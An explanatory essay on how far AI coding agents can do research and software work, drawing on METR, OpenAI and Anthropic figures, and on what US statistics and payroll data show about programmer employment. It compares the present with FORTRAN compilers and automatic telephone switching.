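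The gap is wider at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared OpenAI's and Google's internal figures with an estimate of the best models' horizon at 80% success, which Naam derived by converting other benchmark scores to METR's scale. The estimate for the start of September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. This implies that agents reached 80% success on real work only for tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extending the curve through OpenAI's October figures gives a similar 16 minutes.

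Naam concludes that forecasts built on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do at work. That seems right about AI's current ability, but part of the gap probably comes from how the tasks were measured. METR bases its task times on people new to the code, while OpenAI's tasks belong to researchers who know it. Some of the delegated tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection that Naam addresses. A horizon that doubles every five months is still growing fast, though more slowly than METR's.

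Agents struggle with some tasks whose results can be checked, as well as with tasks that need judgement. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. People can usually measure whether inference code is fast and gives correct output.

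Anthropic's figure is higher. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. That was up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while a person would normally have needed two to three days.

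The 76% success rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, counting a success when the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Engineers also chose which problems to give the agent, presumably ones they thought it could solve. A constant bias in the judge would not explain the rise from 26%, but engineers may have become better at describing problems to Claude.

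### Choosing the next step

Anthropic also tested something closer to a researcher's judgement. In sessions from January to March 2026, it found 129 moments when a researcher took a wrong turn that later wasted time. Models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, decided whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April.

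The researcher was easy to beat at these moments, so Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well. The models' proposals won only about 20% of the time. This also shows that the judge did not simply pick whatever a model wrote, which was a real risk because Hong found that models rated their own output above better human work.

If one set contained the researcher's worse half of decisions and the other the better half, an equally skilled colleague would win 75% of the comparisons in the first set and 25% in the second, because of how Anthropic picked the moments. Mythos Preview's 64% and the models' 20% are both a little lower. This fits a model somewhat less skilled than the people it works with, though a stricter choice of moments would push the colleague's scores further apart and mistakes by the judge would pull them together.

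The model's 64% win rate against bad decisions is useful if the researcher knows which decisions are bad, but researchers find that out only later. A researcher who always took the model's advice would gain at the bad decisions and lose more at the good ones. If every comparison the model didn't win counts as a loss, these figures imply that always following its advice would help overall only if more than about two thirds of the researcher's decisions were bad.

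Anthropic has since tried to measure how much of the whole job Claude does. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic weighted the tasks by how long people would take and relied partly on Claude's own ratings. The 26% share is far below the 80% of merged code that Claude wrote three months earlier, in May.

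### Whether judgement will yield

Anthropic's report raises the possibility that good research judgement is one more ability that AI lacks for a time and then acquires. People once doubted that AI could explain a joke, solve a linguistic riddle or work out what someone else believes, and models learned to do all of these. The scores above rose quickly, and in April Anthropic described Claude agents that ran a research project, with little help, on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

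OpenAI staff interviewed about their work report a similar shift. They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained of "AI slop" and of the agents' poor research judgement. One had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan read the evidence differently in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a November 2026 essay. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. The likely cause is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results and so needs a score for every attempt. A program can check in seconds whether code passes its tests or a proof is valid, and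 can repeat this millions of times. It may take a year to find out whether a company chose the right product, and the answer may still be disputed.

Recent progress fits this explanation. Epoch AI found that the measures on which AI progress had accelerated were mostly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress on other work may not have sped up as much. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the models' weakness on METR's open-ended tasks was not surprising.

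If METR's horizons double every 3.6 months and the horizon for OpenAI's delegated work doubles every five, the ratio between them grows every month, as Kapoor and colleagues would expect. AI is also getting better at the delegated work, as Anthropic would expect. Both readings fit these trends, but they disagree about whether skills from checkable tasks carry over to other tasks. The improvement in Claude's proposed next steps suggests that some do, but the evidence is a single series of results, and Anthropic's own model judged them.

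Programming has more ways to solve this problem than most jobs. A bad design eventually causes outages, slow changes and repairs, and companies keep records of all of these. An AI developer could train a model on these records, which would make design judgement partly checkable. The feedback would be slow and hard to interpret, since a project can fail for many reasons. Learning from the records whether customers needed the software would be even harder.

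Anthropic adds that the answer may matter less than it seems for how fast companies move, because most progress in AI is incremental and people who did nothing but choose directions could steer far more work than before. This is a good argument for higher output per person, but it also implies that some people would remain, and near-complete automation requires that a company would lose little without them.

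### What programmers do now

In October, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, eleven times as much as before. For more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. The median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at the prices outside customers pay, though it presumably costs OpenAI less. Running time measures how much people delegate, but it is a poor measure of how much of the result they keep.

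In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would accept a hypothetical trade of 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If the remaining 60% could do as much with the agents as the full team could without them, the agents would make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1 / 0.6). This is well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff estimated in March, perhaps because the prospect of losing colleagues makes people think harder about what those colleagues do.

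More of the remaining work consists of telling agents what to do. An agent could fix the online shop's German dates within minutes, but somebody still has to decide what the fix should do. In *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to release a system.

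Reviewing also seems to take up more of the day, since code waits longer for review at the firms Chen and Stratton studied. The reviewer's role is changing too. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. Engineers used to do that whole job themselves. Anthropic expects people to stop writing code entirely once AI-written code is as good as theirs, and to review it instead.

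The person who approves code also answers for it when it fails. Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, wrote in a September 2025 blog post titled *90%* that AI had written more than 90% of a new service for sending and receiving email, which had about 40,000 lines of code, but that he was still responsible for running it reliably. Agents can easily produce a system that appears to work but behaves unpredictably under load. When Ronacher asked for a rate limiter, which stops users from sending too many requests, the agent wrote one that worked but stored its data badly and left out the random delays that keep users from all retrying at once. Someone who knows rate limiters can easily fix these flaws, but others may not notice them until the service goes down.

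Programmers may find it harder to keep track of their own work and their team's. One Anthropic employee described days when everything works and nothing they do seems to matter, and others when everything breaks and they realise they have lost track of their own work. Another missed the small favours colleagues used to ask of each other, such as help getting a script to run. Claude is faster, but people also learned from those requests what the rest of the team was doing.

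## Employment of programmers, and two earlier cases of mechanised work

Programmers' duties have changed, but that doesn't show whether employers need fewer of them. The best evidence on whether they do comes from official US statistics and payroll records.

### Programmers and developers in official statistics

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics splits the people who make software into two main occupations. Computer programmers write, modify and test code, according to the Bureau's *Computer Programmers*. They held 121,200 jobs in 2024, and the Bureau expected 6% fewer by 2034. Software developers work out what users need, design the software and plan how its parts fit together. They held 1,717,800 jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*.

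Most developers write code themselves, although the official descriptions suggest that they design software and programmers write the code. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026), two Federal Reserve economists, noted that the government's list of developers' tasks makes coding look like a small part of the job. They decided to count developers as coders after checking how developers describe their own duties.

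Reports of vanishing programming jobs often concern computer programmers, the smaller occupation. Fortune (2025) reported that their jobs had fallen to about half the peak of more than 700,000 in the early 2000s. These numbers are much higher than the Bureau's 121,200, probably because they come from a survey of households, in which people describe their own jobs. The decline began long before AI could write code. FRED's *Employed full time*, which uses the same household survey, shows 689,000 full-time computer programmers in 2000 and 485,000 in 2007. Some of those no longer counted as programmers probably kept doing similar work under the title of developer.

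The decline may have continued quickly in the past two years. WageDex's *Computer Programmers Salary* lists 92,230 programmers in the Bureau's May 2025 survey of employers. A careers site's page, *Computer Programmers*, lists 109,870, apparently from the previous year's survey, which would make the fall 16%.

There are about 14 developers for every programmer, so developers matter far more to the total. Their number grew by only about 1.4% between 2024 and 2025, from 1,693,800 (O*NET OnLine, *National Employment Trends*). The Bureau still projects growth of 10% by 2035, compared with 3% for all occupations, because it expects more demand for AI systems, connected devices and security software. But its previous projection was 16% over ten years, and the one before that was about 18%. Its latest projection for 2035 is about 70,000 developers lower than its previous projection for 2034.

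These projections give little indication of how agents will affect the occupation. According to TechInformed, the Bureau warns that its categories of AI exposure don't distinguish between automating work and helping workers, and cautions against reading them as employment forecasts.

### A slowdown that began in 2022

Crane and Soto grouped developers and programmers with several other occupations in which coding is important. Together they make up about 3.7% of US workers. Employment in this group grew by 4.9% a year before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and by about 1% a year afterwards. In the industries that employ the most coders, growth fell from 6.1% a year to roughly zero.

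Those industries might have been doing badly for reasons unrelated to AI, so Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would have been if every industry had kept the same proportion of them. For example, if a bank with 1,000 staff, including 100 coders, grows to 1,100 staff, it would need 110 coders to keep the same proportion. If it has only 104, something specific to coders accounts for the missing six. After this adjustment for industry changes, coder employment grew about three percentage points a year more slowly after ChatGPT's release than before.

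AI probably doesn't explain why growth in programmer employment first fell, but it may explain why growth has stayed low. Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI wrote only about 5% of American developers' Python functions in 2022, too little to have removed much demand for coders that year. Crane and Soto get a similar result when they leave out 2022 and 2023, so the slowdown lasted into the period when AI was writing a lot of code.

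In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (2026), the economist James Bessen counts a record 2.5 million US software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 (nearly 20%) more than when ChatGPT appeared just over three years earlier. If Crane and Soto are also right, the other coding occupations must have shrunk, and some of the new developers are probably programmers or web developers who changed job titles.

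### Young developers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US firms with more than 26 million workers, to follow workers of different ages month by month. Their main sample covers the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in each month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with, divided them into five groups, and compared people of the same age across the groups. Software development is in the group where a model could help with the most work.

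The first version of the study, from August 2025, found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had held up. The August 2026 revision focuses on all exposed occupations together. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of this age group in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

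This gap opened mostly because employers hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. The decline in young workers' employment was concentrated in occupations where people mainly ask Claude to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mainly used it to learn or to improve their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI substitutes best for knowledge that people can write down and teach, which is most of what new graduates offer, while experienced workers have learned more on the job.

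Other changes affected young workers too. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, and remote work made it harder to train beginners. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, cites two papers that found hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall after the rate rises but before ChatGPT. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind employment in the least exposed fifth, after Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for some of these explanations.

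| What the comparison allows for | Gap by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| nothing | 17.9 percentage points |
| sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| remote work | 15.2 |
| proportion of college graduates | 9.1 |
| all three | 8.0 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap in this test, but adjusting for education halves it, and the last figure is too uncertain to rule out chance. It is hard to know which row is more accurate. If the pandemic damaged students' education, employers might have become less keen on recent graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI mostly replaces what people learn at college, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

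The over-hiring explanation is strongest for software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find almost the same gap when they exclude computer occupations, and only a slightly smaller one when they exclude technology firms. The general pattern therefore doesn't come from the technology industry alone, but a test that excludes software developers can't explain why young developers lost ground. AI and the end of a hiring boom may both have hurt them, as may a 2022 tax change that stopped companies from deducting the cost of software development immediately.

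The pandemic explains part of the fall in exposed occupations generally. Their position relative to the least exposed improved by about 13 percentage points up to mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, which reversed the earlier gain, had occurred by November 2022. Over-hiring in 2020 and 2021 can't easily explain the remaining 17 points, which have come since.

ADP's clients may not represent the whole economy either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 percentage points in ADP's records but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Within professional, information and financial services, the gaps were much closer, at 23 points in ADP's records and 21 in the survey. Many programmers work in these industries, so the ADP figures are probably a reasonable guide for them. Brynjolfsson and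 colleagues describe their findings as early signs and don't claim to have shown that AI caused them.

### Layoffs and job postings

Companies sometimes attribute layoffs to AI, and these claims need checking as much as the figures they publish for how much of their code AI writes. An executive who cuts staff because sales are weak, or because the company hired too many people in 2021, may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient. In October 2025, Amazon announced about 14,000 job cuts in a message that also described how AI was changing companies, so many people connected the two. Within days its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least" and blamed the company's culture.

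A company that had replaced programmers with AI should be able to show that it delivers as much software as before with fewer people, and that it hasn't moved the work to contractors or staff abroad. If AI layoffs were common, more people would be leaving exposed jobs, but ADP's payroll records show the opposite. Chen and Stratton likewise found no significant fall in the number of engineers at firms that adopted agents. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a California study that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. Some companies' claims of AI layoffs may therefore be true, but any such layoffs have not yet had much effect on the national figures.

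Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, treat software engineering as the best test of AI's effect on jobs because AI's abilities are most advanced there. The absence of mass layoffs is therefore more informative than it would be in other professions. But most firms had used agents for less than two years by mid-2026, so the absence of layoffs so far is weak evidence that AI won't replace software engineers later.

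Job postings react to a change in demand sooner than employment does, but they are harder to interpret. Software postings on the job site Indeed more than doubled between early 2020 and early 2022, then fell to roughly a third below their pre-pandemic level by 2025. Much of that fall came before AI wrote a large share of code, which supports the over-hiring explanation. Postings have since become less reliable because generative AI makes them easier to write. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that it leads employers to advertise more jobs they have less intention of filling. A recovery in postings in 2026 could therefore overstate the recovery in hiring.

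### How much more software people would have to buy

The number of programmers equals the amount of software people buy divided by the amount each programmer produces. If output per programmer doubles, employment falls unless people buy at least twice as much software. Suppose 100 programmers make 100 units of software a year, and AI then lets each of them make two units:

- If customers buy 150 units, 75 programmers can make them.
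- If customers buy 200 units, the 100 programmers keep their jobs.
- If customers buy 300 units, employers need 150 programmers.

The effect on employment depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices, or the elasticity of demand. If output per programmer doubled, programmers' pay were the whole cost of software, and competition passed on all the savings, the price would halve. With an elasticity of *e*, customers would then buy 2^*e* times as much software, and employment would change by a factor of 2^(*e* − 1). An elasticity of 0.5 would cut employment by 29%, and an elasticity of 1.5 would raise it by 41%.

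Demand has to be more responsive than this when software has other costs, such as computing, sales and support. If programmers' pay makes up 60% of the price, doubling their output cuts the price by only 30%. Customers would then have to buy twice as much software to keep the same number of programmers employed, which takes an elasticity of about 1.9.

In Bessen's figures, demand for software has so far grown faster than developers' productivity. Software output, adjusted for price changes, has grown by about 9.3% a year. Output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Together, these rates imply that employment could grow by about 5% a year at the earlier rate of productivity growth and 3% at the later one. Bessen calls the recent rise in productivity only suggestive, because three years is a short period.

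Bessen concludes that a 50% improvement in productivity from AI should create jobs, as earlier improvements did. This seems right if the improvement takes a decade, as it did at the old rate. But software output growing at 9.3% a year takes nearly eight years to double. If AI doubled output per developer in three years and output kept growing at 9.3% a year, employment would fall by about 35%. Output would have to grow by 26% a year to keep employment from falling.

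It might do that, because cheaper software should attract more buyers. Many small firms still run on spreadsheets and would presumably like something better. Crane and Soto expect this response to be stronger in the long run, since businesses need time to develop new products. Programmers could therefore lose jobs for several years even if demand eventually catches up. Use of new apps has stayed flat despite the surge in their number, which is weak evidence that people may not want twice as much software of every kind.

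Demand can also level off after growing for a long time. In Bessen's main example, machines replaced most of the labour needed to make cloth during the 19th century. The price fell so far that people bought much more cloth, and employment in textiles grew for over a century. By the mid-20th century people had plenty of clothes, so further price cuts no longer raised sales by much, and employment fell.

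Most employers haven't reached the point where this matters. At the firms in Chen and Stratton's latest data, agents raised finished work by about 14%, which the normal growth in software output would absorb in a year and a half. The fourfold gains that Anthropic's staff reported would take much longer to absorb.

### Compilers and the number of programmers

Computers have already taken over almost all of what programmers used to write. In the early 1950s most programmers wrote instructions that corresponded closely to the individual operations of a particular computer. Compilers let them write in a language closer to algebra or English and translated it into those instructions. IBM released one of the first widely used compilers, for the language FORTRAN, in 1957.

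John Backus, who led the IBM team, explained the motive for FORTRAN in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*. The programmers at a computing centre usually cost at least as much as the computer, and the computer spent a quarter to a half of its time on debugging. Programming and debugging could therefore make up three quarters of the cost of running a computer. Programmers doubted that a machine could write efficient code, and Backus thought FORTRAN would struggle to gain acceptance if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones.

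*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, the 1957 paper by Backus and colleagues, describes one early job. A programmer who had taken a one-day course wrote 47 FORTRAN statements in four hours. The compiler turned them into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The programmer found one mistake in the output, corrected a statement and ran the job again. They estimated that writing the instructions by hand might have taken three days, plus time for debugging, so FORTRAN made the work about six times faster. (Backus's team chose the example and acknowledged that this made it a poor measure of FORTRAN's usefulness.)

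Programmers adopted FORTRAN even faster than the AI share of code has risen recently. According to Backus's history, by the autumn of 1958 FORTRAN produced more than half of the machine instructions for the roughly 60 sites that had the IBM 704, the computer it was written for. Compilers later came to write nearly all machine code, yet programming grew from a tiny occupation in the 1950s to more than 300,000 jobs in 1980, by Fortune's figures.

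After compilers arrived, someone still had to decide what a program should do. The programmer in the 1957 example had to understand the problem, choose a method, express it exactly in 47 statements and work out why the first answer was wrong. Many more problems became worth solving by computer once programs took hours to write instead of days and computers became far cheaper. Some workplaces had employed "coders" who only translated other people's plans into machine instructions. That job largely disappeared, while programming as a whole employed more people.

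### Telephone operators

Telephone operators had a very different experience. Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied what happened when AT&T, which dominated the American telephone industry, replaced operators with automatic switches. An operator connected a call by plugging a wire into the right socket on a switchboard. With automatic switching, the caller turned a dial and equipment at the telephone exchange connected the call. In 1920 AT&T was the largest employer in the country, and operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young women.

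AT&T switched one city or exchange at a time, which let the researchers compare similar cities with and without the new equipment. They dated each change from newspapers and company archives, and focused on 2,846 cities with populations of up to 100,000, of which 261 had switched by 1940. After a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell immediately and permanently by 50% to 80%. These jobs had made up about 2% of that group's employment, but because turnover was high, the change may have closed off a first job to as many as 10% to 15% of the young women in some cohorts.

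Women who reached working age after the switch were just as likely to have jobs as women in other cities. They became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers instead, for similar or slightly lower wages. Job advertisements for these occupations rose after the switch, which suggests employers were finding uses for the available workers. The recovery was weaker in cities that depended on manufacturing and in those hit hard by the Great Depression.

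The women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross used family-history records to follow individual women between censuses, even when marriage had changed their names, and compared operators with similar working women. Ten years later, operators in cities that had switched were less likely to be working, and those who still had jobs were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Some had found other work in the telephone industry, but older women in particular tended to leave the workforce.

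The change was also slow. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023) reports that inventors had developed automatic switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began adopting it only in the late 1910s and took decades to finish. Operators once made up more than half of its workforce, and nearly every other part of the business depended on how they connected calls. Software companies face a similar problem on a smaller scale when faster coding leaves their reviewers with a backlog. They are still moving much faster than AT&T did, because coding agents don't require new wiring.

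### Which case programming resembles

The two cases differ mainly in how much of the job the machine took over. Connecting calls was almost all of a local operator's work, so automatic switches left operators little to do. Compilers took over a laborious part of programming and left the rest to programmers. They also made programs much cheaper, and people wanted many more of them, whereas dialling had only modest effects on the price and quality of telephone service and so did not create new work for operators.

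| | Compilers | Automatic switching | AI-written code so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task the machine took over | writing machine instructions | connecting calls | writing code |
| Part of the job | large, but with problem-solving left over | nearly all | about 11% to 30% of a typical developer's day |
| Effect on price | large fall in the cost of programs | modest | unclear |
| What happened to the occupation | grew for decades | fell by 50% to 80% among young women in the cities affected | still growing, but slowly |

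By these measures, programming now looks much more like the compiler case. AI writes more than half of the code at some companies, but developers spend most of their time on other things, and software output is still growing quickly. The narrow occupation of computer programmer is shrinking while the number of developers rises, which also resembles the disappearance of the 1950s coders.

But the resemblance may not last. A compiler only translates, while coding agents can already do some fault investigation, design and code review. Each improvement in those abilities lets AI take over more of the job, which makes programming more like the telephone case. Demand for software can't protect programmers' jobs if AI can meet that demand without them.

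Dialling also worked because callers knew exactly whom they wanted to reach and could enter the number themselves, so they no longer needed an operator. A customer who wants software often has only a vague idea of it, and finds out what is missing after using it. As long as customers find it hard to say what they want, someone will have to make the idea precise, though it might not be a programmer. Crane and Soto point out that people in other occupations may begin to do coding tasks with AI's help, so an accountant might get a working tool from an agent without asking the software department. Some work that programmers used to do could then move into accounting jobs.

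If programming is automated as telephone switching was, it may hurt different people from those losing out now. So far the losses have fallen on young people looking for a first job, while experienced developers have kept theirs. Among telephone operators, newcomers found other work, and the women with the most invested in the occupation suffered most of the losses.
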